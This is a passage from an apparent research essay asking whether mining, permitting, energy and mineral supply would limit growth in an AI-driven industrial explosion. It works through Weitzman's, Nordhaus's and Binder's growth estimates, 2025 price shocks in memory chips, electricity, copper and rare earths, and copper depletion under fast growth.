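Comparisons between countries suggest that getting a permit for a mine can take longer than the technical work of planning it. Manalo (2023) reported that permitting can take seven to ten years in the United States but only around two in Canada and Australia. Geologists and engineers in all three countries have much the same knowledge, so greater intelligence would not close that gap unless it also changed how governments decide. Changing the law can shorten permitting considerably. Under a new state law, the Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan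 got its permit just over a year after its owner finished the feasibility studies.

A lack of funding can delay a mine even after the studies are complete. The owners of Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine finished their feasibility study in 2011 but did not start production until 2018, partly because they had trouble securing funds, according to Manalo (2024). The International Energy Agency found that investment in critical minerals fell 9% in 2025. Better evidence about a deposit might reassure investors, but it would not remove the risk that prices fall before the mine opens.

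Mines have been taking longer to go from discovery to opening, even as exploration technology has improved. Those that opened between 2005 and 2009 took 12.7 years on average, while those that opened between 2020 and 2023 took 17.9. Manalo's 2026 article shows an even larger increase since the 1990s, but that comparison is misleading. Its sample includes only mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years.

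### Why stronger systems might do better

A mine that opens in 2026 after the average wait uses a deposit discovered around 2010, before today's AI existed. Even if an AI had found a hundred excellent deposits last year, copper output would be much the same today. The lack of AI-discovered copper on the market is therefore almost no evidence about what current systems can do, let alone what a superintelligence could do.

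The failures in materials research also came partly from mistakes that a better mind could avoid. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a separate program to estimate, from the formula alone, how likely each target was to come out disordered. The three new compounds all scored 20% or less, while nine of the ten targets that turned out disordered scored above 50%. Filtering by this score would have avoided several failed experiments, although at least nine low-scoring targets failed in other ways. The researchers also learned only after a more thorough search that earlier papers had reported some of their compounds. A superintelligence that had read the whole literature could have told them before they started.

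GNoME, MatterGen and KoBold's planning program each help with only one or two steps. A superintelligence could work on every step at once, for example by predicting a crystal, finding a cheap way to make it and designing the factory. It could also look for rich deposits where a mine would be easy to build. At the Resolution copper project in Arizona, geologists found the ore in 1995, but Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and production may not start until the mid-2030s. A superintelligence could not settle that dispute with better geology, but it might find enough copper elsewhere to make the site unnecessary.

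How much faster the physical steps could go depends on whether they can run in parallel. A hundred robotic laboratories can test a hundred times as many crystals as one, and with fifty drill rigs KoBold could have drilled its holes in months instead of years. But crews sinking a mine shaft can't start a section until they finish the one above it. They typically sink 50 to 100 metres a month, so a shaft 1,700 metres deep takes about one and a half to three years. Digging more shafts would not reach the ore sooner, so an AI would have to find a faster way to dig or a shallower deposit.

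## What material limits cost the economy, and how abundant intelligence changes that

How much an economy would gain from faster mines and better materials depends on how much scarcity costs it now. Economists who have tried to measure that cost have mostly found it small.

In *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion*, Weitzman (1999) compared the real world, where wells and mines gradually run down, with an imaginary one where the yearly supply of each mineral stays constant forever at today's extraction cost. He asked how much more people could consume, on average, in the imaginary world.

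Answering this directly would take forecasts of reserves, technology and substitution for centuries ahead. Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions one can read the answer from today's rents instead:

loss = (P × E) / (C + I)

P is the resource rent per unit, E is the quantity extracted in a year, and C + I is consumption plus net investment, or net output. Suppose a country produces $100 a year, of which $1.50 is rent on oil. If the oil never ran out, the country could consume $100 a year indefinitely. Because it does run out, the country has to invest the $1.50 to make up for the shrinking stock, and can keep consuming only $98.50. The rent also reflects how hard the oil will be to replace, since owners who foresee a severe shortage will demand a higher price today.

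In 1994, the rents from 14 minerals came to $341 billion, or 1.5% of the world's net output. Weitzman lowered this estimate of the loss to 1.1% because technical progress raises consumption with or without mineral limits, which makes the loss proportionally smaller. He found it hard to see how the loss could exceed about 2%.

Oil and gas earned 83% of these rents. The nine metals on the list, including copper, iron ore and gold, together earned rents equal to only about 0.12% of net output.

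The method assumes that owners judge the future correctly, so Norgaard's objection to scarcity prices applies to it in full. If owners in 1994 overestimated how much oil was left, the rents were too low, and so is the estimate. The estimate also leaves out pollution.

The spigots supply only the quantities people used in 1994, and extraction still costs what it did. The 1% is therefore the value of minerals never getting scarcer, a much smaller change than having as much as anyone could want. Multiplying the prices and quantities in Weitzman's data gives total spending of about $810 billion, so even if all 14 minerals had been free, the direct saving at that year's level of use would have been under 4% of net output.

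### The drag on growth

Nordhaus (1992) used a more generous comparison in *Lethal Model 2*, a reply to the sequel to *The Limits to Growth*. He estimated how much faster the economy would grow between 1980 and 2050 if resources were available in any quantity at the prices of the time.

| Source of drag | Output lost by 2050 | Growth lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 points |
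| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 points |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 points |
| Climate change | 2.0% | 0.029 points |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 points |
| Total | 19.4% | 0.309 points |

Half of the drag comes from fuels. Copper, which Nordhaus and his colleagues studied in detail, accounts for about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative, and the climate estimate in particular dates from the early years of such research.

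A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same total. Suppose land and exhaustible resources each earn 10% of income and capital earns 20%. Population grows by 1% a year, which leaves less land and fewer resources per person, and resource use falls by 0.5% a year as stocks run down. The drag is then:

(0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5%) / 0.8 = 0.31 points a year

Dividing by 0.8 accounts for the investment that the lost output would have funded. Charles Jones and Dietrich Vollrath teach this calculation in their textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* (2013), where the drag is about 0.3 points.

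More recent data suggest that the 20% share for land and resources is too high. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, found that natural resources earned less than 5% of world income, with no trend between 1970 and 2020. Their figure covers fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not urban land. World population doubled in that time, so the resource share should have risen if resources were hard to replace.

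Eden and Kuruc used this share to weigh two effects of a larger population, which spreads resources more thinly but produces more ideas. They concluded that the ideas matter more, and that the resource share would have to be about ten times larger to reverse the result. This result is encouraging for AI, which also adds minds, but it applies to small increases in population, and AI workers need chips, buildings and power of their own.

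These estimates support the claim that materials need not slow a takeoff, since depletion has slowed growth only slightly so far. They also suggest that escaping material limits would not by itself make people much richer. Removing every item in Nordhaus's table would raise growth in income per person from 1.29% a year to 1.6%, so incomes would double in 44 years instead of 54. Weitzman estimated that technical progress was worth perhaps 40 times as much as an end to depletion. If a superintelligence made people rich, it would probably do so mainly through better products and methods, with cheaper ore contributing little.

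The drag would be larger in a takeoff, because it rises with the growth of everything else. In the simple calculation, suppose AI and robots make up the workforce and double in number every year, while the supply of land and resources stays fixed. Output then grows by about 68% a year instead of 100% if land and resources have a 20% share, and by about 92% if they have a 5% share. Both rates are still very fast, but the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which keeps the resource share constant however scarce resources become.

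### Why a small cost share can mislead

A cost share measures what a little more of an input is worth. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved more generally that when an industry becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the percentage improvement times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For example, if an industry with sales equal to 4% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by 0.04%.

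Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, pointed out that this rule can fail badly for large changes. Electricity producers and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so Hulten's rule implies that losing a large part of either would be equally harmful. But shoppers can go to another store, while most of the economy stops without electricity.

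The oil shocks of the 1970s show the difference in practice. Crude oil cost $3.50 a barrel in 1972 and $11 in 1974, and after a second shock it peaked at $37 in 1980. Spending on oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that by 1980 oil production was 13% below its earlier trend. Hulten's rule, with oil's share in 1972, puts the loss of world output at:

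1.8% × 13% = 0.23%

Their correction uses the average of the shares before and after the shock:

½ × (1.8% + 7.6%) × 13% = 0.61%

The loss is therefore almost three times what one would have estimated from the 1972 cost share, though still well under 1%. The estimate leaves out other damage from the shocks, such as lost spending and financial trouble. The shortfall could also be much larger than 13% in a takeoff if factories multiplied much faster than mines.

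The production function in the section on substitution can be used to estimate the effect of larger changes. Suppose a resource accounts for 5% of costs and its supply halves while all other inputs stay the same. Output falls by about 3% if the elasticity is one, by 10% if it is 0.25, and by 41% if it is 0.05. The starting share is 5% in all three cases, so the share alone isn't enough to predict the loss.

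Cutting the supply of a resource also lowers output more than an equal increase raises it. At an elasticity of 0.25, an unlimited supply of the resource would raise output by only 1.7%, because the economy would soon run short of workers and machines to use it. Baqaee and Farhi found the same asymmetry in a model of American industry, where large losses in oil and gas do far more harm than equally large gains do good. Estimates like Weitzman's are therefore a fair guide to how little people would gain from ending depletion in an otherwise unchanged economy, but they are of little use for an economy in which everything except materials has become a hundred times more plentiful.

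Slow sectors have already held growth back in this way. As an economy grows, it spends a rising share of its income on whatever improves slowly, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that American productivity rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, but would have risen by about 87% if each industry had kept its 1948 share of sales. The usual examples of slow sectors are services that depend on human labour, such as teaching and nursing. If AI made that labour plentiful, mining or power supply could become the slow sector instead.

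### When thinking becomes cheap

If materials were the slow sector, their owners would collect a growing share of income. The table uses the same production function, with a resource that is fixed in supply and starts at 5% of income.

| Growth of other inputs | Resource's share if ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 times | 98% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
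| 100 times | almost 100% | 84% | 20% | 5% |

The share that Eden and Kuruc measured has not moved like the table's left columns, but the supply of fuels and minerals grew throughout the period. The table shows what happens when supply stops keeping up.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose earlier work on exhaustible resources was much more optimistic about growth, reach a similar result for AI. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution* collects quotations that summarise their argument. Once machines can do human work, building more machines adds labour. Growth then depends on a factor that nobody can produce more of, such as land, and "all the benefits of technological progress will accrue to that factor". Human wages fall because people compete with machines for the land.

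They add that a government could tax these gains and share them out without harming production, since owners cannot respond by making less land. This works better for land than for copper. A heavy tax on copper rents would not change how much ore exists, but it would give companies less reason to look for more.

In other models, the bottleneck is machines. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), production needs both physical capital and thinking. When AI can replace human thinking, thinking stops being scarce, and the income of both people and AI shrinks relative to income from physical capital. This is a milder bottleneck than land because people or robots can build more machines. It would last only if the machines needed something in fixed supply.

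Some growth models assume from the start that material limits won't hold back growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists energy, the electricity grid, cooling and the limits of chip-making as things that could slow AI, then assumes that enough investment will overcome them. That assumption is reasonable for studying other questions, but fast growth in such a model is not evidence that materials would permit it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys this literature, in which forecasts range from explosive growth to growth limited by a few bottlenecks. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how easily one input can replace another.

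Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, challenges the idea that cheap production must enrich the owners of scarce things. Song's economy has an automated good that AI makes ever cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as well-placed land, and everything else. The total rent on the fixed good is:

p × S = (β / γ) × (M − q × X)

Here p is the rent per unit, S is the amount of the fixed good, M is the economy's stock of general resources, and q × X is what people spend on the automated good. The ratio β / γ is how much people value the fixed good relative to everything else.

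Suppose M is 100, β / γ is 1, and people spend 40 on automated goods. The rent is then 60. If AI halves the price of automated goods and people buy 50% more of them, spending falls to 30 and the rent rises to 70, because people use the savings to bid for land. But if they buy three times as much as before, spending rises to 60 and the rent falls to 40. Landowners gain only if purchases of automated goods grow by a smaller factor than the price falls.

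This correction is useful, but it applies more to beachfront houses than to copper. In Song's main model, people enjoy the fixed good directly, and none of it is needed to make the automated good. If people buy three times as many robots because they are cheap, the price of land may fall, but demand for copper and electricity will rise unless each robot needs much less of them.

An extension of the model that more closely resembles the case of materials fixes the stock of computing hardware and lets technology improve. If people want only a certain amount of output and each chip can do more and more, the rent on chips falls almost to zero even though nobody makes new ones. If output instead has a hard cap that technology cannot lift, the rent persists, and in Song's simulation it rises from 446 to 607. Whether copper owners would grow rich thus depends on whether better engineering reduces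 the copper needed per machine faster than the number of machines rises.

Hassler and colleagues give a reason to think that engineering could keep up. In their model of the world economy, research on saving energy keeps energy's long-run share of income stable. The size of that share depends only on how much other progress society must give up to save more energy. If AI sped up energy-saving research and other research equally, that trade-off might change little, and resource owners would not end up with all the income.

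The weak point of this argument is that the model allows energy efficiency to improve forever. Steelmaking can become only about twice as energy-efficient before it reaches its physical limit, while computing can improve by a factor of millions. For something like steel, the owners' share could stay stable for a while and then rise once efficiency stopped improving, unless people found ways to do without it.

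The distribution of ownership would then matter more than it does today. In Song's model, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of the fixed asset and their share of other purchasing power. With equal weights, someone who owns 10% of the land and has 2% of the other purchasing power uses 6% of the land. Someone who owned nothing and had lost their wages to AI would get no land, however cheap manufactured goods became.

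### What AI demand did to prices in 2025

The AI building boom offers an early test of these models. If AI is lowering the price of cognitive work, the things whose supply it cannot yet increase should become more expensive. Prices from 2025 provide the cleanest test because the Iran war affects prices in 2026.

Memory chips show the clearest effect. The price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip on the open market rose from about $7 in September 2025 to about $25 two months later. AI processors need a special kind of memory that takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. The three companies that make most of the world's memory moved production towards it, which left fewer chips for phones and computers. No tariff or accident explains a rise of this size, but AI demand was not the only cause. The companies had held back investment after a slump in 2023, and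 worried buyers probably made the shortage worse by stockpiling.

The shortage arose because the companies had too few factories, which take years to build. Silicon itself is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. In the terms of Song's model, memory-makers earned a rent because output had hit a temporary cap.

Electricity follows a similar pattern in parts of the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to set the price it pays power plants for being available when demand is high. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and reached the legal maximum of $329 in the next auction. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025–26 to data centres, including some not yet built. Plant closures and new rules that gave many plants less credit for reliability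 also pushed up the price.

The effect on household bills is less clear. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity use grew faster tended to have smaller increases in retail prices, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. AI demand raises prices mainly where it grows faster than the supply of power plants and power lines. As with memory, the shortage is of equipment and of permission to build it.

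Copper is a much weaker case. Its price in London rose by about 40% in 2025 and passed $12,000 a tonne in December, and many commentators cited AI as a cause. A large data centre contains very roughly 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Building 10 gigawatts of data centres in a year would take about 300,000 tonnes, or 1.3% of the world's annual mine output, not counting the copper the grid would need to supply them.

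A single accident had an effect of about the same size. In September 2025 a mudflow killed seven workers at Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper mines. The mine's operator expected to produce about 270,000 tonnes less copper in 2026 than planned. Accidents at mines in Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had already reduced supply that year.

Traders also rushed copper into the United States before a threatened 50% tariff, which raised American prices and drained stocks elsewhere. When President Trump exempted refined copper at the end of July, American copper futures fell by about a fifth within a day. AI may still have contributed more to the year's price rise than the tonnage it used suggests, because copper users and mines can't adjust quickly, so a small shortfall can raise the price a lot. But we can't identify AI's effect from the price alone.

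Rare earths, by contrast, became expensive because of export controls. China refines most of the world's supply, and in April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Within about a month, the European prices of both had roughly tripled, while prices inside China moved far less. A worldwide surge in demand, from AI or anything else, would have raised prices in both markets.

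China had already used this method with gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. It began requiring export licences for them in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025, after a trade truce with the United States, it suspended that ban and the wider rare-earth controls it had announced a month earlier. Other countries have restricted exports simply to raise prices. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, halted cobalt exports in February 2025 because prices were so low, and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled over the year.

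Export controls create rents even when the resource is not being depleted, and better technology can weaken them only slowly. A superintelligence might design a motor that needs no dysprosium, or a cheaper refinery to build outside China. But a government can stop exports overnight, and even with a perfect design, manufacturers would need time to build the refinery or retool their factories.

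## How fast material supply could grow in an AI takeoff

How long a shortage lasts depends on how quickly people or machines can build new mines, refineries and power plants. Demand would also be growing during a takeoff, and fast-growing demand quickly uses up even an enormous stock.

Suppose people use Q tonnes of a material this year and their use grows at a rate g. After T years they will have used Q × (e^(gT) − 1) / g tonnes. Setting this equal to the stock S gives the time until it runs out:

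T = ln(1 + gS/Q) / g

For copper, with mines producing 23 million tonnes a year, the results are:

| Stock of copper | Tonnes | Lasts at 2% growth | Lasts at 59% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 million | 31 years | 5.5 years |
| Resources | about 5,600 million | 89 years | 8.4 years |
| The whole continental crust | about 600 trillion | 660 years | 28 years |

The 59% is Damon Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. Like Binder's other estimates below, it is a continuous rate, so output rises by 80% in a year and doubles every 1.2 years.

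The crust holds about 600,000 times as much copper as the reserves, but at 59% annual growth it would last only five times as long. How long a stock lasts depends on the logarithm of its size, so making it ten times larger adds a fixed number of years, about 115 at 2% growth and fewer than four at 59%. Disputes about the size of the stock therefore matter much less in a takeoff than disputes about the growth rate.

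In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply the same reasoning to energy. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. By their own rule, growing five times as fast cuts the time to about a fifth, which would turn centuries of expansion into decades. They overstate the effect when they say it would turn millennia into decades.

For copper, the formula is too generous because it assumes that use rises smoothly from today's level. Mines now add about 3% a year to the roughly 800 million tonnes already in use. An economy that grew by 59% a year with the same amount of copper per machine would need about 470 million tonnes a year from the start, twenty times current mine production. At that growth rate, the reserves would last 16 months and the resources three and a half years. Recycling would barely help. If machines lasted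 ten years, scrap from old ones would supply less than 0.3% of the copper needed for new ones.

A robot economy would need less, because it could use aluminium instead and would build few houses. But the mines would still have to multiply before the rest of the economy could grow that fast.

### The stages of an industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation with the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by talking an untrained person through repairing a pump. In the second, robots and automated factories replace the workers and build copies of themselves. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny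 machines would assemble products atom by atom, though nobody has built such an industry.

In a Forethought research note, Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to speed up during the second stage. In most industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. From data on these declines, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

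Suppose there are a million robots, their number initially doubles in a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, a middle value. The first three doublings would take three years and the next three a year and a half. After 18 doublings and almost six years, there would be 262 billion robots, doubling in less than a week. If each one needed as much copper as today's economy contains per person, about 100 kilograms, they would need 26 billion tonnes, nearly five times the world's copper resources.

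With one doubling instead of three, weekly doubling would arrive after two years with only 64 million robots, and copper would hardly limit growth. With five, weekly doubling would require a quadrillion robots. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether materials would stop the acceleration. It also comes from industries where engineers usually had years to learn from each doubling. A reader of the research note suggested that superintelligences would learn more from each doubling than people do, which is plausible but untested.

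### The von Neumann growth rate

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast they could all grow together.

A simple model economy makes only steel and machines. Producing a tonne of steel a year takes one machine, and producing a machine a year takes one machine and half a tonne of steel. To make 100 machines a year, the economy therefore needs 100 machines to build them and another 50 to make the steel. Adding 100 machines to those 150 is a growth rate of 67% a year. If iron ore gets poorer and each tonne of steel takes two machines, the economy needs 200 machines to make 100, and growth falls to 50%.

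This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which a set of production processes can expand if all output is reinvested. For many industries the calculation has the same form:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. Only one growth rate g lets every industry expand together indefinitely.

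Binder took these numbers from US government tables covering 398 industries in 2017 and replaced the human workers with robots and computing power. Labour then costs very little. A $30,000 robot working around the clock could do work worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

| Assumption added | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running day and night | 85% | 10 months |
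| Robots and computing cost money | 79% | 11 months |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 70% | 12 months |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six | 59% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

The estimates do not depend much on using American data. Using a coarser method, and assuming free labour and factories running as they do today, Binder got 54% for the United States and an average of 54% for 16 rich countries.

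The reason to take these numbers seriously is that the equipment exists and factories already run this way. The calculation requires no new science beyond AI and robots good enough to replace the workers. However, it estimates what production methods allow, and it assumes that mines can always deliver more ore if they have enough equipment.

### Ore, oil and sunlight

Poorer ore barely slows growth in Binder's model. The table shows how the growth rate changes from its 78.8% baseline if an extractive industry needs more equipment per unit of output.

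| Industry | 2 times the equipment | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 78.6% | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Iron, gold, silver and other metal mining | 77.9% | 75.2% | 64.3% |
| Oil and gas | 73.0% | 58.2% | 23.3% |

Metal mining uses so little of the economy's equipment that even large increases in the amount it needs slow growth only slightly. Binder expects poorer metal ores to reduce growth by about two percentage points in total.

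That is good evidence for the first three doublings, but not much beyond them. An economy ten times today's size would be mining copper ore close to Skinner's mineralogical barrier. Beyond that barrier, by Binder's figures, the energy needed to extract copper could jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The table stops at twenty. At 59% growth, the economy would be ten times larger in about four years.

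Oil would run short by the time the economy had quadrupled. Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

Switching to electricity avoids this but slows growth, because power plants and batteries take a lot of equipment to build. At the costs Binder's source projects for 2030, growth would be 68% with solar panels alone, 50% with nuclear power and 45% with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. None of these rates includes construction delays.

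The 59% estimate therefore looks too high for an economy without fossil fuels. Binder doubled the equipment in mines and wells partly to account for the switch to renewable power, but this lowers growth only to 70%, far above the 45% for solar with storage. Delays would reduce that 45% to roughly 40%, which means doubling in about 21 months. In a later summary for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also says that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. Even this may be optimistic, because the model runs its factories day and night, and a four-hour battery cannot power them until morning.

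Solar power also needs metal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 3,600 terawatts of solar power, about 200 times the world's present energy use, would take 20 billion tonnes of copper. It counts 6.58 billion tonnes as available, but this counts reserves twice, because the resource figure it adds them to already includes them. Without the double counting, the total is 5.6 billion tonnes, enough for about 1,000 terawatts, or 56 times present use. Energy use could therefore still double nearly six times if nothing else used copper.

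### The first doubling takes longest

Today's economy cannot start growing at these rates because it makes too few of the goods used to produce other goods. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would need to make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Metal production would need to rise from 0.6% of output to 6.7%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Binder measures the economy's size by its energy production, since every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to build. If new equipment worked immediately, energy production would first double in 2.4 years. If half of output were reinvested and new equipment took six months to start working, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3 years.

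This usefully corrects the idea that an economy would double within a year of the first capable robots. But the model has only 71 broad industries, so it cannot show whether a narrower industry, such as copper mining or chip-making, would keep up. Readers commenting on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part, debated whether semiconductors would become the bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings. Input-output tables do not record that a dollar's worth of chip-making equipment is harder to copy than a dollar's worth of steel shelving.

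### Faster methods

All these estimates assume that factories keep using 2017 methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets factories switch methods, but only to ones that exist or have existed.

An economy of robots could copy itself faster than today's economy because it would need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll software, and could run its average factory more like its best ones. It would also use less durable machines, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years would do most of its work after it had become a negligible part of the economy. It could also return to older methods that use less equipment per unit of output, since American manufacturers have replaced workers with machinery over the past seventy years. If labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017.

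Binder's central estimate, which combines these changes, is a growth rate of 100% to 200%, or a doubling every four to eight months. The most secure part of the estimate is the gain from removing offices and similar overheads. How much cheaper engineers could make machines is mostly guesswork, and Binder did not recalculate how quickly the new methods would use up resources.

The series contains several starting rates, which are easy to confuse:

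| Rate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 79% | 398 industries, today's methods, no delays |
| 71% | The same economy grouped into 71 industries |
| 59% | 398 industries, with dearer extraction and delays |
| 88% | Delays cut to the minimum and no human overheads |
| 115% | No human overheads and apparently no delays |
| 48% | The same as 115%, but powered by solar panels |

The gap between 79% and 71% is an artifact of averaging fast and slow industries together, but the drop from 115% to 48% is a real effect of replacing fossil fuels with solar power. That drop is much larger than in the earlier calculation, where solar panels without storage cut growth from 79% to between 61% and 74%, depending on their price. Binder's own work therefore doesn't settle how much switching to solar power would slow a takeoff.

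### How quickly can a power system copy itself?

Binder has also looked at what advanced technology might allow, starting with energy. The energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that was needed to build it. No economy that relies on the system can grow faster than

g = 1 / energy payback time

A solar farm today takes about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build, mostly because its panels are built to last for decades. Binder designed a system to last one year. The panel is a thin plastic film with light-absorbing layers of perovskite, rolled out on the ground and stapled down. Batteries store power for the night by reversibly rusting iron. With transmission lines 1,000 kilometres long, this system would generate the energy used to build it in 10.4 days.

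The factories that make the panels take energy to build too, and in a fast-growing economy they are too young to have spread that cost over much output. Including them turns the limit into a quadratic equation, with g measured per day:

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Construction delays raise this to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with up to twelve days lost at each step of the supply chain, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days.

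No one has built such a system. Researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst lasts hundreds of hours, not a year, and nobody makes this type of panel on a large scale. Still, the result is fairly robust, because the energy required is spread over many components and no single one determines the total.

That limit applies only to energy, though. In a model of today's industries, making all energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 115% to about 150%, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains, could be more restrictive than either energy or mining. The rest of the economy would therefore hold back a power system that could double in 16 days much of the time.

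The new system would also run short of some elements. The table gives quantities in millions of tonnes. The world now uses about 18 terawatts.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Needed for 1,000 terawatts | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would run out first, at roughly three to four times today's energy use. Neither shortage looks decisive, because seawater contains plenty of iodine and engineers could probably design a cell without caesium. Copper would last until panels covered most of the land, because this design needs roughly a sixth as much copper per unit of power as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates. This difference is a good example of resource-saving technical change,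 although the two figures may not measure power in the same way.

Once growth stopped, an economy using panels that last only a year would have to replace all of them every year, so it would need to recycle nearly all of its caesium and tin.

### The fastest expansions on record

Simon's optimism relied on supply having plenty of time to respond. The best test of whether supply could respond in a takeoff is the fastest that people have ever expanded the supply of a material or a source of power.

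| Expansion | Increase | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| American aluminium, 1939–1943 | more than fivefold | about 43% |
| World solar electricity, 2010–2024 | about 65-fold | about 30% |
| World lithium mining, 2016–2024 | about sixfold | about 22% |
| Chinese steel, 2000–2010 | fivefold | about 16% |

Binder's 59% is higher than all of these, but not wildly so. Each of these industries could draw workers, electricity and machines from slower-growing industries, which a whole economy can't do. But they also depended on human workers, who can't be manufactured. The record makes growth of 20% to 40% in a single material quite believable, but it doesn't directly support 59% growth in every material at once.

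### Permits, pollution and demand

Delays become more costly as growth speeds up. In a simple model from the third part of Binder's series, new equipment starts working after L years, and the growth rate solves

g = k × e^(−gL)

where k is the growth rate without delays. If k is 79%, a delay of six months lowers growth to 59%, two years to 37% and four years to 27%.

Binder's fast cases assume that AI eliminates all the time spent on regulation, which is a very large assumption for mines. American mines can take seven to ten years to get permits. An economy growing by 59% a year would be more than sixty times larger after seven years, so the mines that opened then would have been planned for a far smaller economy. Applying early for thousands of permits could solve this, but only if officials and the people living nearby agreed.

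Binder argues that regulation could slow an industrial explosion but hardly stop it, because the factories would move to whichever country allowed them and that country would grow rich. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, offer a historical parallel. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its textile technology from spreading by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the ban. The argument is persuasive for robots and factories but weaker for ore deposits, which cannot move to a country with looser rules. The export controls of 2025 show how much one government can do when it controls most of a metal's supply.

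The model also puts no price on pollution. At today's ore grades, a typical open-pit mine moves about 700 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Supplying 470 million tonnes of copper a year that way would mean moving about 330 billion tonnes of rock. Even if robots did the digging, some people would have to live near the waste.

Demand could eventually limit growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that consumed half its output could still double every 20 months, and a tenfold increase takes only a little over three doublings. After that, growth would continue only if the owners of the machines wanted still more of them, for instance for armies or computing. Binder makes the political prediction that competition between countries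 will supply that motive.

### Possible, but how likely?

Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, because a von Neumann growth rate is how fast an economy would grow if its owners reinvested nearly everything in machines that make machines, which no country has ever tried.

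Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, judged explosive growth about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all human work. They defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year.

Their starting estimate was pessimistic, a 40% chance that a new bottleneck, such as land or energy, would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They got it by applying a simple statistical rule to history. Economic growth has become about thirty times faster since the first farming societies, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. An estimate based on a single event is weak evidence, and they lowered it after looking at specific resources. Humanity has built on only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and could capture about a thousand times as much energy as it uses. That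 leaves room for output to grow a hundredfold even without better efficiency. They concluded that resource bottlenecks were unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

An economy growing 30% a year would grow a hundredfold in under 18 years, so room for a hundredfold increase would not last long. The estimate also covers total land and energy, not the mines and power plants that would have to open each year.

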